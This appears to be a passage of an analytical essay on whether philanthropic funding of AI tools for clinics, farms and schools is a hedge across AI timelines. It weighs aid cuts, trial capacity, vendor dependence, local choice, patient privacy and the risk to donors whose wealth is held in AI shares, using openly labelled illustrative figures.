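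Covid vaccines went from their first human trials to emergency approval in under a year, which shows that testing can be much faster. But that speed required huge sums of money, regulators who gave the vaccines priority, existing trial networks with tens of thousands of volunteers, and a virus that was infecting people everywhere. A malaria vaccine has to be tested where many children catch malaria, so its trials can't be run in Boston. The Covid example supports both Amodei's optimism and the case for building African trial sites in advance.

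Trials can also speed up discovery. Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* argues that better trial data would help researchers design the next drugs. AI models need this data from human trials, especially small early ones. If nobody runs those trials for neglected diseases, AI will have less to learn from and may be worse at designing drugs for them.

### Diseases without customers

Cheaper drug discovery won't by itself produce medicines for neglected tropical diseases. Even if AI finds a promising drug for one of them at almost no cost, a company still has to pay for years of trials and then sell the drug to people with very little money, which makes lung scarring a more attractive target commercially.

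According to Rethink Priorities, redirecting research towards these diseases will take "push" or "pull" payments. A push payment funds some of the research in advance, as the Gates Foundation's work with Anthropic on polio and pre-eclampsia does. A pull payment rewards success, for example through a promise to buy 50 million doses of any vaccine that meets a set standard. Pull payments should become more attractive if AI makes discovery cheap, because more teams can then compete for the reward. But the reward also has to cover the cost of trials, which AI may not reduce much.

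A new drug also needs a health system that can use it. Jacomassi writes in *AI for Health*, a summary of other work by Rethink Priorities, that finding more cases through AI diagnosis helps only if someone can treat them. Similarly, a malaria cure helps only if it gets from the capital's airport to patients.

### How much time would preparation have to save?

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, according to the figure Mousa gave Dimagi. Suppose AI produces a vaccine that would prevent nearly all of these deaths. Each day of delay would then mean more than 1,600 deaths. If bed nets save one life per $5,000 (again a placeholder), spending $30 million on them would save 6,000 people. Spending the $30 million on preparation would save at least as many if it brought the vaccine forward by four days.

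The vaccine may never appear, or something else may hold it up. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives early and, if it does, a one-in-ten chance that such a vaccine appears and the grant removes a real obstacle. The preparation then has a 2% chance of helping, so it would have to save about six months when it does. A regulator that can approve the vaccine in six months instead of a year could save that much time, but a policy report seems much less likely to.

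This calculation leaves out other diseases, and including them would strengthen the case for preparation. It also generously assumes that one grant could remove an obstacle for the whole world, when most sites and regulators serve a single country. For a country with a twentieth of the world's malaria deaths, $30 million would have to save ten years.

### Might preparation become obsolete too?

An AI that could cure malaria might also be able to do all the later work of getting the cure to patients. It could review a drug application overnight, handle the paperwork for a trial, direct drones and robots that deliver vaccines, and plan roads and power lines. If so, AI would supersede the skills of a regulator who spent 2027 learning to assess new drugs, along with the charity's Hausa clinic aid. The case for preparation therefore depends on a forecast that AI will transform laboratory research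 much more than the work of getting treatments to patients.

Some obstacles would be hard for any AI to remove quickly. A trial that measures lung capacity over a year can't finish sooner unless the regulator accepts an earlier sign that the drug works. An AI can recommend approval, but a government has to decide whether to let it approve drugs and who is responsible for its mistakes. Parents may not volunteer their children for a trial run by strangers, however well the software has planned it. Drones need factories, spare parts and permission to fly.

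Preparation is also useful if the forecast turns out wrong. A trial site can test old drugs for new uses, and a payment system can deliver today's cash transfers. If AI does solve delivery for everyone, the funder will have wasted some money, but the loss will matter least then because the world will be much richer. This argument is weaker if AI solves delivery only for countries that can pay, because poor countries would still need help and might have trained people for systems nobody uses any more.

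This objection seems to apply more to the studies in Coefficient Giving's call than to the physical and legal preparation. An 18-month research programme on taxes that starts in early 2027 will finish in mid-2028, when an AI may be able to produce a similar report in an afternoon. The programme would still have been worth funding if a finance ministry had changed its tax law by then, or if the ministry's staff trusted the researchers enough to ask for help when wages started to fall.

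## What could the strategy cost, even if the tools work?

An AI tool that works can still leave people worse off if the money for it would have done more good elsewhere. It can also make a clinic dependent on one company, displace something local people wanted more, or expose patients' records.

### Money that could have bought vaccines

Governments are cutting aid faster than ever before. Donor countries gave $174.3 billion in 2025, down from $215.1 billion in 2024, according to the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries. After adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, the OECD first put the fall at 23.1%, then revised it to 23.3% in June. Pollard (2026) reports in *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI* that 26 of the 34 wealthiest nations gave less.

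Health aid has fallen even further. OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026) puts it at 63% below its 2022 peak in 2026, back to the level of 2008, with more cuts planned until at least 2028. Countries such as Malawi, Mozambique and Uganda depend heavily on this money and have little room in their own budgets to replace it. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre that measures health aid differently, estimates $39.1 billion for 2025 and forecasts $36.2 billion for 2030, according to Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025). American cuts may be smaller than experts expected, since a bipartisan bill in Congress includes $9.4 billion for global health, according to Think Global Health's *One year post-USAID, global health funding stuck in limbo*.

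In his 2026 annual letter, Gates warned that 12 million more children could die by 2045, or about 600,000 a year, if health funding falls by 20% (Pringle, 2026). This IHME projection assumes that the cut is permanent (*Gates Foundation releases 2025 Goalkeepers report*). With a 30% cut, it rises to 16 million. Health aid in 2025 was already 26.9% below its 2024 level (Fortune, 2025), which puts it between the two scenarios. The number of deaths could still be lower than in either scenario if donors reverse the cuts or poor countries spend more themselves.

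AI didn't cause these cuts, and the Gates Foundation's AI spending is too small to make up for them. That spending is $500 million a year, about 1.2% of the $40.8 billion drop in aid. Suzman told Bishop that efficiencies from AI can't replace the lost billions either.

The foundation would probably have given away most of its AI money anyway. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, it first announced its plan for a $9 billion budget in 2022. That was before it made its first grants for language models. Fast Company reports that the budget will stay at that level for five years, though Suzman calls it a floor and says that good investment returns could raise it. While the total is fixed, spending on AI leaves less money for other programmes.

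The loss then depends on which programme gets less money. Suzman has admitted that the foundation's early work on American schools didn't have the impact it wanted, as Fortune's *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (2026) reports. If AI tutors replace more of that work, pupils may lose very little. The loss could be larger in health. If the $200 million a year for health AI came entirely from programmes that prevent one death per $5,000, the placeholder used earlier for bed nets, the tools would have to prevent 40,000 deaths a year to match them. This is close to a worst case, because some of the money pays for vaccine research that the foundation might have funded without AI.

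The foundation is also closing some programmes, including one on digital financial services, according to Fast Company. There is no evidence that this money went directly to AI. But it is an odd time to close that programme, because payment systems could be very useful if transformative AI comes early. The foundation still has a separate programme on digital public infrastructure.

The foundation's main defence is that it has protected its core work. At least 70% of its funding over the next 20 years will go towards preventing the deaths of mothers and children and controlling infectious diseases, according to the Associated Press. Gates also presents AI and "increased generosity" as complementary, and Suzman told Pollard that "we haven't given up on the U.S." as a donor. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the foundation is abandoning global health, but it doesn't settle the question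 about vaccines, because an AI tool for clinics can count towards the same 70%.

Pilots also take up staff time, which is harder to trace than money. A pilot needs an official to approve it, nurses to learn the tool and someone to mend the tablets. In a small district, those may be the same people who keep the vaccination records. The cuts have already made such people scarcer. In the Center for Global Development's *AI, Gender Equality, and Self-Healing*, Kehinde Ajayi describes women's organisations losing experienced staff. Ajayi also laments cuts to the Demographic and Health Surveys, which help governments see who is missing out on services. A funder that wants better data for AI could start by paying for those surveys.

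### When the credits run out

The AI companies' contributions are more likely to be additional, because a company that gives away computing time would probably not have spent the same amount on bed nets. But recipients usually have to use the gift on the company's own products, as with Anthropic's credits for Claude.

Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) found in *Funding AI for Good* that technology companies often support grantees with their own products. Microsoft, for example, offered time on its Azure cloud service. Money for running a tool after its launch was much rarer. Google's AI Impact Challenge asked applicants how they would sustain their work after the grant, without making clear whether Google might keep paying. A climate programme funded by Canada and Sweden expected grantees to find the money themselves.

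When credits end, the model may be easier to pay for than the support, connectivity and devices needed to use it. Suppose Horizon1000 reaches all 1,000 clinics, each with 20,000 visits a year, and the model costs four cents a visit, as it did at Penda. The model would then cost $800,000 a year across the network. If support, connectivity and replacement devices cost $5,000 per clinic, as in the earlier invented example, they would add $5 million. A health ministry might manage the first sum, or switch to a cheaper model. It is more likely to struggle with the second, especially if the donated engineers have left.

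AI companies regularly retire old models, and a tool that relies on one stops working until its developers connect it to another. Switching can be quick, but the new model may behave differently, for instance by raising more alerts or recommending a drug that the clinic doesn't stock, so someone has to repeat the safety tests. A charity whose grant has ended may no longer employ a doctor or an engineer who can do this, and its nurses could lose a tool they rely on.

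The Gates Foundation tries to limit this dependence. According to Fortune, it requires companies to offer products they develop with the foundation to poorer countries without any markup, and it prefers open-source products that work with other systems. But the pricing rule only limits profit, so prices can still rise if the companies' costs do. Prices could also rise without any increase in costs if the World Bank is right that AI companies currently charge less than their costs.

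Open models offer better protection. A charity can keep its own copy, which no company can withdraw and will work the same way next year. The charity still has to pay for computers to run the model and people to maintain it. An open model that works poorly in Hausa is no use as a replacement in a Hausa-speaking clinic.

Open language data lets a local company train a replacement if a foreign supplier leaves or raises its prices. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* reports that members of the foundation's language coalition, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, aim to build shared data under open licences that any developer can use. Google is also paying for more than 150,000 hours of recorded speech from every district in India, according to Pollard.

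The companies have their own reasons to take part. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic told Pollard that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular", and shared recordings would help to fix that. But the coalition's statement sets no minimum contribution and no penalty for members that do nothing. Suzman said the coalition's governance was still being worked out, though a secretariat will track what each member has promised.

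Before the grant ends, a funder could check how dependent a tool is by asking the charity to run it for a month on a second company's model, or an open one, and to pay the bill from the charity's own budget.

### Who decides what AI should be used for?

In *How the Gates Foundation's CEO plans to shape its last 20 years* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026), Suzman says the foundation has never had more influence, for the unhappy reason that governments have cut their aid. A health ministry that has lost its American funding can't easily turn down a large grant for AI, even if it would rather spend the money on something else.

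*Funding AI for Good* looks at how funders describe such grants. Lin and colleagues searched for funding programmes that apply AI to social problems, found 296 links, and followed references to others. They chose 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements for close study. These 35 documents came from 23 funders, dated from 2017 to 2025, and were worth about $410 million in total. One researcher sorted the passages in each document by theme and another checked the results. The team then placed the themes on a spectrum from "techno-centric" approaches, which start from the technology, to "balanced" ones, which also draw on knowledge of the people and place.

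Many of the documents applied AI to huge problems such as public health, and several treated AI as the solution without explaining who would benefit or how. In one call, UNICEF suggested using AI to find schools and clinics in satellite images, but didn't make clear what the maps were for. The call was open to technology start-ups that already had a working prototype, and didn't mention any need to consult local people. Google scored applicants to its AI Impact Challenge on their use of AI, so a proposal to solve the same problem without AI could not have won.

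When funders did ask for local involvement, they usually wanted advice on a project whose purpose was already set. Some asked only when the tool was nearly ready to use.

The 2025 study shows how funders write, which is weaker evidence about what happens in practice. The claim that funding changes which problems people work on comes mainly from interviews that Lin and other colleagues published in 2024. Staff at community organisations told them that funders influenced the problems chosen, the solutions considered and the definition of success. The 2025 study doesn't count how many documents fell at each end of its spectrum, and it covers only English-language programmes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample isn't representative and that a call for proposals doesn't show which projects get money.

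Some funders did better. The Gates Foundation's 2023 call for language-model projects required researchers in low- and middle-income countries to lead them, and favoured proposals that sent at least 80% of the money there. Wellcome, a British health foundation, got fewer South African applications than it expected for a mental health prize. For the next round, it brought in the African Population and Health Research Center, which now helps to run EVAH, to take the main role in managing the prize. The organisers also allowed more time and planned to include someone who had lived with mental illness on the selection panel.

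In October, Suzman wrote in the Gates Foundation's updated principles that progress starts with listening to communities "rather than assuming solutions from the outside". The foundation's staff may work that way, but the $1 billion pledge specified AI before any ministry could choose something else.

Ajayi suggests that funders balance "picking things" with "picking people", or trusting local organisations to decide what to fund. Women's rights groups had a median annual budget of $22,000 in 2023. A group that size would find it very hard to refuse $100,000 for a three-month chatbot project, even if its members didn't want a chatbot.

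Local choice has drawbacks too. A ministry might buy something popular that doesn't work, and a small charity may not know what AI can now do. But a funder could learn a lot by asking recipients what they would choose. Horizon1000, for example, has up to $50,000 per clinic. If Rwandan clinic managers could spend that sum on anything and most chose AI software, the worry about agenda-setting would be much weaker. If they chose solar panels and another nurse, the funder would need a good reason to overrule them.

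### Access and safeguards

According to Pollard, the Gates Foundation focuses more on widening access to AI than on funding safeguards. How much this matters depends on which danger the safeguards would address. A clinic's patients need protection from bad advice and leaked records, while the risk that someone uses AI to build a biological weapon affects everyone.

The notes that a clinic's AI tool sends to an AI company's model could reveal that a patient has HIV or has been attacked by her husband. Deleting her name may not hide her identity if she is the only woman in the village who gave birth that week. She should know who keeps the notes, for how long, and whether the company can train new models on them. She also needs a way to refuse, which is difficult when the AI checks every visit and there is no other clinic.

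Suzman's *The first principles guiding our work with AI* (2023) addresses much of this. It commits the foundation to regular privacy checks, informed consent, a way to opt out, and materials in local languages. The foundation also planned an ethics committee of outside experts. The principles include no penalty for grantees who break them and no procedure for patients' complaints, although individual grant contracts may be stricter.

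The foundation's principles of protecting privacy and sharing data as widely as possible can also conflict. Sharing crop prices is harmless, but a voice recording can identify the speaker, and nobody can recall every copy if she changes her mind. The language coalition promises to respect privacy, consent and "data sovereignty", meaning people's control over their own data. Pollard reports that one member, Mozilla Data Collective, runs a platform where communities set the terms for sharing their recordings.

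The foundation also promised to start with a few uses and expand as the evidence grew. Trevor Mundel, its president of global health, has urged donors to take "a reflective and slower approach". He warned that errors from a rushed rollout could destroy trust and set AI back, according to Devex's *Can we all get on the same page with AI*. Suzman, by contrast, wants work on languages to go "full speed ahead". The two positions are compatible, since collecting recordings with consent is less risky than advising on a sick child. Mundel's advice is harder to reconcile with a plan for 1,000 clinics, because the Penda trial found no clear benefit to patients.

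EVAH is the foundation's best answer to the charge that it neglects safeguards. According to the Gates Foundation, EVAH's studies test whether tools work and can also examine what they cost and whether patients and staff trust them. The foundation's share of the funding is $20 million, equal to about 5% of the roughly $400 million it has pledged for AI in health. But tools keep changing after studies end. About one red alert in 25 at Penda was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so a large network would need someone to keep checking the advice after the researchers leave.

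The foundation mostly looks to governments to address the dangers of AI in general. Suzman told Pollard that they must regulate AI's effects on cybersecurity and children's development. In his annual letter, Gates called a biological weapon designed with open-source AI a greater risk than a natural pandemic. That concern is in tension with the foundation's preference for open-source products, though a small model built to teach fractions is very unlikely to help a terrorist make such a weapon. The foundation could reasonably support open datasets and small models while being much more careful about powerful ones.

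Others want philanthropy to do more. Writing for other funders, Allison Scott, head of the Kapor Foundation, lists harms to privacy and greater surveillance of vulnerable communities among AI's dangers, and worries that a select few hold most of the power over it (Scott 2025). Ajayi recommends funding groups that investigate such harms, including the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute.

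The foundation could reasonably argue that biological weapons and loss of control over AI should be left to funders that specialise in AI safety, because its own strength is getting useful products to poor people. That argument is much less convincing for patient records, because the foundation chooses which clinic tools to fund and can write consent, security and independent checks into the grants. Spending 1% of the health money on outside auditors would give them about $4 million over two years.

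## Is the strategy a hedge, or a bet on one scenario?

Funding AI tools for clinics, farms and schools is mostly a bet on one scenario rather than a hedge across AI timelines. The tools do best if AI keeps improving while poor countries change slowly, and betting on that may still be a good idea. Funding trial sites and drug regulators could be a hedge against transformative AI arriving early, but only if its arrival makes them more useful.

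### How much of its value does a grant keep?

Toby Ord's Forethought essay contains a simple version of the calculation. A book takes about five years to have much effect, counting the time to plan, write and publish it. Ord thinks there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, so a book project keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise expect. This assumes that a book that comes too late is worthless.

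Most grants pay out over several years, and some of the benefit may continue after transformative AI arrives. To allow for both, multiply each year's benefit by:

S + (1 − S)r

S is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by the end of that year, and r is the share of the year's benefit that remains if it has. For Ord's book, S is 0.8 and r is 0, so arrival would wipe out the benefit.

Three illustrative grants each fund something that does one unit of good a year while in use. Bed nets protect families in years 1 to 3. An AI tool takes a year to build and helps patients in years 2 to 4. Trial capacity takes four years to build and is useful in years 5 to 19.

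If the chance of arrival is 5% each year, S is 0.95 in the first year, about 0.90 in the second and about 0.86 in the third. With r at 0, the nets do an expected 2.71 units of good instead of 3, or 90% as much.

| Grant | Good done without transformative AI | Share kept at 5% a year | Share kept at 16% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets, years 1 to 3 | 3 units | 90% | 71% |
| AI tool, years 2 to 4 | 3 units | 86% | 60% |
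| Trial capacity, years 5 to 19 | 15 units | 55% | 16% |

The 5% rate is close to Ord's forecast for the first twelve years, giving a 23% chance of arrival within five years and 46% within twelve, compared with his 20% and 50%. After that, it assigns too little probability to very late arrival, to which Ord gives substantial weight. The 16% rate suits a funder with short timelines, since it puts the median arrival about four years away.

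These inputs are all assumptions, and a grant that keeps a smaller share of its value can still be more cost-effective. If the yearly chance of arrival is 16%, trial capacity keeps only 16% of its value, but that is still 2.4 units, compared with 2.1 from the nets and 1.8 from the tool. If all three grants cost the same, trial capacity would be the most cost-effective until the yearly chance passed about 17%. If it cost twice as much as the nets, it would be less cost-effective than they are at 16% but more cost-effective at 5%.

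A project that isn't robust to an AI-transformed world can still be the best one if it starts with a large enough advantage, as the trial capacity example shows. The forum post *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* argues that such projects are "unlikely to be the best use of resources", but that doesn't follow from their lack of robustness. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce benefits, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

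The results also depend on how long transformative AI takes to affect poor countries after it arrives. If its effects take five years to reach a clinic in Malawi, the nets and the tool will have done all their good by then. With a 16% chance each year that transformative AI arrives, that delay would let trial capacity keep 39% of its value instead of 16%.

The tool can also become obsolete without any transformation of society. In *Most donors get risk wrong*, Lewars (2026), who advises large donors, retells a case from Jonathan Jackson, head of the technology organisation Dimagi. A randomised trial of an AI mental health programme was halfway through collecting data when the company behind its language model retired the model, and the researchers couldn't finish. If a tool has a 20% chance each year of going out of use for such reasons, on top of the 5% chance of transformative AI, it keeps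 only 45% of its value. Patients lose less if something as good replaces it.

### When early arrival makes a grant more useful

Trial capacity may be worth more after transformative AI arrives, if AI produces many more drugs that need testing. In that case r is above 1.

| Value of r for trial capacity | Share kept at 5% a year | Share kept at 16% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 37% |
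| 0.5 | 78% | 58% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 145% | 184% |

Shorter timelines make the grant worth less if r is below 1 and more if r is above 1. Trial capacity keeps 55% at 5% a year with an r of 0. At 16% a year, an r of about 0.47 is enough to keep the same 55%.

Nobody knows r for a real trial site, so a funder should average it over several possible futures. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI-designed drugs make the site one and a half times as useful, and a 60% chance that it becomes worthless, because AI finds another way to test drugs or because of a catastrophe. The average r is then 0.6, and the site keeps 66% of its value at the higher rate. That is far better than 16%, but shorter timelines still make the grant less valuable. The average r would exceed 1 only if the site became more than two and a half times as useful in the good case.

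The other two grants probably have a lower maximum r. For a net, r is at most about 1, and for the tool it is likely to be close to 0, since a general assistant can replace the tool.

### Applying the strict definition

For the Gates Foundation, a hedge would have to do well when its vaccines and other health programmes do badly. If transformative AI comes early and its cures reach everyone, much of that work will no longer be needed, but the clinic tools will become obsolete at about the same time. If it comes early but doesn't reach the poor, vaccines will be needed as much as ever, and general assistants may still replace the tools. If it comes late, the vaccines do well. The tools don't offset a loss elsewhere in any of these cases, so they aren't a hedge across timelines for this foundation.

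The AI tools might instead be a hedge against aid cuts. Those cuts could leave clinics with fewer staff, and software that let one nurse treat more patients would be most valuable just when ordinary programmes were struggling. Trials so far haven't shown that the tools can do this.

For a foundation that mainly funds AI safety research, the bad case is that transformative AI arrives late. Anything that does more good if it arrives late than if it arrives early has some value as a hedge, but the AI tool has very little. In the example above, the tool does 3 units of good if transformative AI arrives late and 2 if it arrives in year 4. Trial capacity with an r of 0 does 15 units in the late case and none in the early one, so it is a much better hedge for this funder.

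The same trial site can therefore be a hedge for either foundation, depending on r. If early AI makes the site useless, the site hedges the safety funder's bet on early arrival. If early AI makes the site much more useful, it hedges the health funder's slow programmes, which early AI might make unnecessary. A funder needs an estimate of r to know which kind of hedge it has bought.

### Ord's line between hedging and betting

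Ord uses "hedging" to mean giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, and he recommends this to governments, academics and civil society. He tentatively suspects that specialists are already "actively betting" on early arrival, but it is hard to see everything they do.

On this view, whether a strategy is a hedge or a bet depends partly on how much effort goes to one scenario. If early arrival has a 20% chance, a field that devotes 35% of its effort to it is hedging, while one that devotes 90% has largely given up on the other scenarios, which together have an 80% chance. The effort figures are invented, and Ord doesn't say what share would turn a hedge into a bet.

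A farm chatbot isn't a hedge in Ord's sense, because it doesn't prepare anyone for early transformative AI. It doesn't fit his advice for long timelines very well either. He expects the world of 2035 to look quite different, with other leading companies and perhaps a different kind of AI, so he recommends less enthusiasm for plans that depend on the specifics of today's world. A chatbot built around a 2027 model depends heavily on those specifics. His examples of work with long-term benefits include founding a research field and training promising students, which are much closer to training drug regulators than to building an app.

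Ord considers the portfolio of a whole community, or of humanity, as well as that of one donor. Most spending on AI serves customers who can pay. A fund for African-language data looks more like a hedge when viewed alongside that spending, because it would help most if companies neglected those languages. It offsets the risk that poor people get left out, which could happen on any timeline.

### A bet on the middle case

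AI tools help only if AI is good enough to improve a nurse's or farmer's decisions and society hasn't changed so much that the tools are pointless. Both conditions hold in a middle case where AI is strong but life in poor countries hasn't yet been transformed.

Several forecasts describe something like this. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to improve quickly while organisations adapt slowly. Rethink Priorities thinks the most likely outcome includes real but partial gains in areas such as health and farming, with most of the productivity gains going to economies that are already productive. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) is more hopeful. It suggests that AI could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, but this depends on governments closing the gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions.

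The middle case also has to last long enough. If transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, there is an 81% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of the tool's fourth year. If the annual chance is 16%, that probability falls to 50%.

The table compares a tool with bed nets of the same cost, using invented units of good. The tool does twice as much good as the nets in the middle case and less in the others.

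| Case | Bed nets | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | 3 | 1 |
| AI gets much better, but poor countries change slowly | 3 | 6 |
| AI transforms society within a few years | 2 | 1 |

If the first and last cases are equally likely, the tool is the better choice whenever the middle case has more than a one-in-three chance. That is a modest requirement, and a funder could sensibly make the bet. If the tool does only 4 units of good in the middle case, the chance of that case has to be above 60%. If it does only 3, the same as the nets, the tool is never the better choice.

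The argument depends at least as much on how well the tools work as on when transformative AI arrives. Even a funder who is sure of the middle case needs evidence that the tools would outperform bed nets in it, and the clinic trials haven't provided that. The case for monsoon forecasts is stronger, because farmers act on them within a season and the cost per farmer is very low.

In *Before the next pilot graveyard*, Fairless calls narrow uses such as weather forecasting and clinical decision support laudable and potentially worthwhile, but writes that they "do not address the fundamental transformation challenge posed by AI". This is a fair criticism of presenting such tools as preparation for transformative AI, but a weaker objection to the tools themselves, since bed nets don't address that challenge either and are still worth funding.

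### Does adding enabling investments make the strategy robust?

A funder can reply that nobody has to choose between tools and preparation, because the tools help people soon, and the data, skills and trial sites should remain useful if the tools become obsolete. The World Bank's World Development Report partly supports this view, arguing that importing AI tools isn't enough and that countries have to adapt AI to local languages and institutions. Rethink Priorities similarly wants funders to pay for delivery systems alongside the tools.

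We can test the idea with the three illustrative grants. The next table shows how much good each does for the same assumed cost, depending on when transformative AI arrives, assuming r is 0 for the nets and the tool.

| Grant | Arrival in year 4 | Arrival in year 10 | Arrival after year 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI tool | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Half tool, half trial capacity with r = 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
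| Half tool, half trial capacity with r = 2 | 16 | 14 | 9 |

If trial capacity becomes worthless when transformative AI arrives, the mix does a third as much good as the nets in the early case. If AI doubles the usefulness of trial capacity, the mix does more good than the nets for every arrival date. Trial capacity needs an r of only about 0.27 for the mix to match the nets when transformative AI arrives in year 4.

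The totals make the mix look better than it is, because they are calculated as if a grant for trial capacity did as much good each year as an equal grant for nets. They also leave out the chance that both halves of the mix fail together. A clinic without power or staff can't use the AI tool or run a drug trial.

The split between tools and preparation also matters. About a tenth of the Gates Foundation's $1 billion AI pledge is clearly for enabling investments, mainly language data. The true share may be higher, since some of the health and education money will pay for training and evidence. With 90% on tools and 10% on trial capacity, r would have to be 0.8 for the mix to match the nets in the early case. A funder that wants a robust mix would probably have to move much more money from tools to preparation.

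### Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell

Coefficient Giving takes both global health and short AI timelines seriously. In July, it raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommended programmes from $175 million to $1 billion. Its call for proposals on global health and transformative AI is worth only $10 million to $30 million.

The GiveWell money goes largely to direct health programmes, not AI tools. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) lists, for example, $6.1 million for vaccination teams in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and $6.3 million for antibiotics for infants in Burkina Faso. A large randomised trial found that this kind of mass antibiotic treatment cut child deaths by about 14%.

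The increase is mainly because Coefficient Giving expects much more money later, both from its largest funder, Good Ventures, and from other donors. It would rather spread spending evenly over time than save for a spike, since the best opportunities cost less to fill before more donors arrive. It also wants to give charities time to grow.

Transformative AI is a secondary reason. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures think it could make the world "massively richer" if people manage it safely, which would reduce the need for aid. A dollar invested at 5% grows to $1.28 in five years. If transformative AI would end the need for aid, the formula gives that dollar an expected value after a five-year wait of 99 cents on Ord's timelines (a 5% yearly chance of arrival) and 53 cents on the shorter ones (16%).

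Good Ventures has also long preferred to give faster, and Coefficient Giving is now deferring more to that preference. One drawback is that the funder will now pay up to $100 for an extra year of healthy life, twice the earlier limit, so its last dollar does about half as much good as before.

Coefficient Giving is also on track to commit over $1 billion this year to AI safety, security and related training, up from $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It uses the word "hedge" about this AI work. One of its teams plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others "hedge across different possible timelines". In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger likewise describes spreading the funder's AI giving across work that seems "robustly good across many different futures".

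Compared with $1 billion of AI safety work, the health programmes are a robust option rather than a hedge. They don't do especially well if advanced AI arrives late, which is when the safety research would lose much of its value. Berger does see modest diversification value in GiveWell's safer grants, but a colleague involved in the decision thinks that comparing cost-effectiveness already accounts for this.

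The timing of the money is a bet. Coefficient Giving itself calls the increase "a bet on laying the groundwork" for other donors, who may never appear. GiveWell made $418 million of grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving's allocation is about as large as that expected 2026 total. The increase is a one-off, so if the new donors don't come, charities that have hired staff and moved into new regions may have to shrink again.

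### When the donor's wealth depends on AI

Coefficient Giving says much of the future funding it expects depends on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets". It doesn't name them, but it most likely means shares in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures, got most of their money from Facebook, now Meta, but they have also moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle (Coacci 2025, *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*).

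Much more could come from new donors. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that $370 billion of charitable assets could come mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Giving away 10% of that a year would amount to $37 billion, about four times the Gates Foundation's budget. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Ransohoff thinks the yearly figure could approach $100 billion if share values double and donors give faster. If values instead fell by 60% and donors gave 5% a year, it would be about $7 billion. Nobody knows how much of this money would go to global health.

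A donor with AI shares has a different problem from one with a broad mix of investments, because the first donor's budget changes with the scenario.

| What happens | The donor's wealth | The need for health aid |
|---|---|---|
| AI booms and its gains reach the poor | Rises | Falls |
| AI booms but its gains bypass the poor | Rises | Stays high |
| AI disappoints and its shares crash | Falls | Stays high |
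| AI does serious harm and its shares crash | Falls | May rise |

In the second case, the shares are themselves a hedge, because they provide more money when AI has done little for the people who need it. The last two cases are the dangerous ones. Lewars warns that a fall in AI valuations would cut most of the effective altruism movement's funding all at once, when each remaining dollar was worth most. AI hardware and chip companies lost more than $1 trillion in value in July.

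The obvious hedge is to sell some of the shares. Suppose a donor has $100 million in AI shares that are equally likely to triple or to lose 80% of their value. Keeping them yields $160 million on average, more than selling now. Suppose also that a dollar of aid does 0.5 units of good after a boom, because poor countries are richer, and 1.5 units after a crash, because other donors have less to give. Keeping the shares then produces 150 million units of good in the boom and 30 million in the crash, an average of 90 million. Selling them all now produces an average of 100 million, so selling is better even for a donor who cares only about the expected good.

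That result reverses if the boom bypasses the poor and a dollar does as much good in either case. Keeping the shares then does more good, by 160 to 100. The decision to sell therefore depends on whether AI's gains would reach poor people, which is also one of the main uncertainties about the grants.

Some donors have considered the opposite strategy, mission hedging, which means buying investments that rise when the problem they work on gets worse. A donor who fears that AI will close off factory jobs in Ethiopia might buy AI shares to have more money if it does. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, an essay for AI safety funders, explains why this works less well than an ordinary business hedge. A baker with a 10% profit margin loses half the profit if wheat, the only cost, rises by 5%, and a contract for future wheat follows the price exactly. A small speedup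 in AI doesn't make a donor's money that much more valuable, and AI shares follow AI progress only loosely.

The essay found a correlation of about 0.2 between an industry's revenue and its share returns, where 1 would be a perfect match. It took 0.5 as an upper limit for a carefully chosen AI hedge, and usually favoured a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. Its figures date from 2022 or earlier, so they don't cover the current boom, during which the correlation may have risen.

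A short forum post, *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, raises the worry that AI shares would collapse in scenarios where AI goes badly and donations matter most. It also gives the counterargument that shares would most likely fall because AI had turned out less powerful than expected. Weaker AI would make AI safety work less urgent, which would partly offset the loss for a safety funder, but children would still be catching malaria and a health funder would have less money to protect them. A health funder therefore has more reason than a safety funder to sell AI shares.

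If the shares keep rising, a donor who sells will end up with less to give. Many employees of AI companies can sell only at set times, and some choose not to sell even then. When Anthropic's staff could sell shares in April, buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted. Lewars, who runs a health fund that could gain from donors following his advice, also suggests that donors work out how much they can securely promise for two years. Setting that sum aside in cash would let a charity keep its nurses and vaccination teams through a crash.

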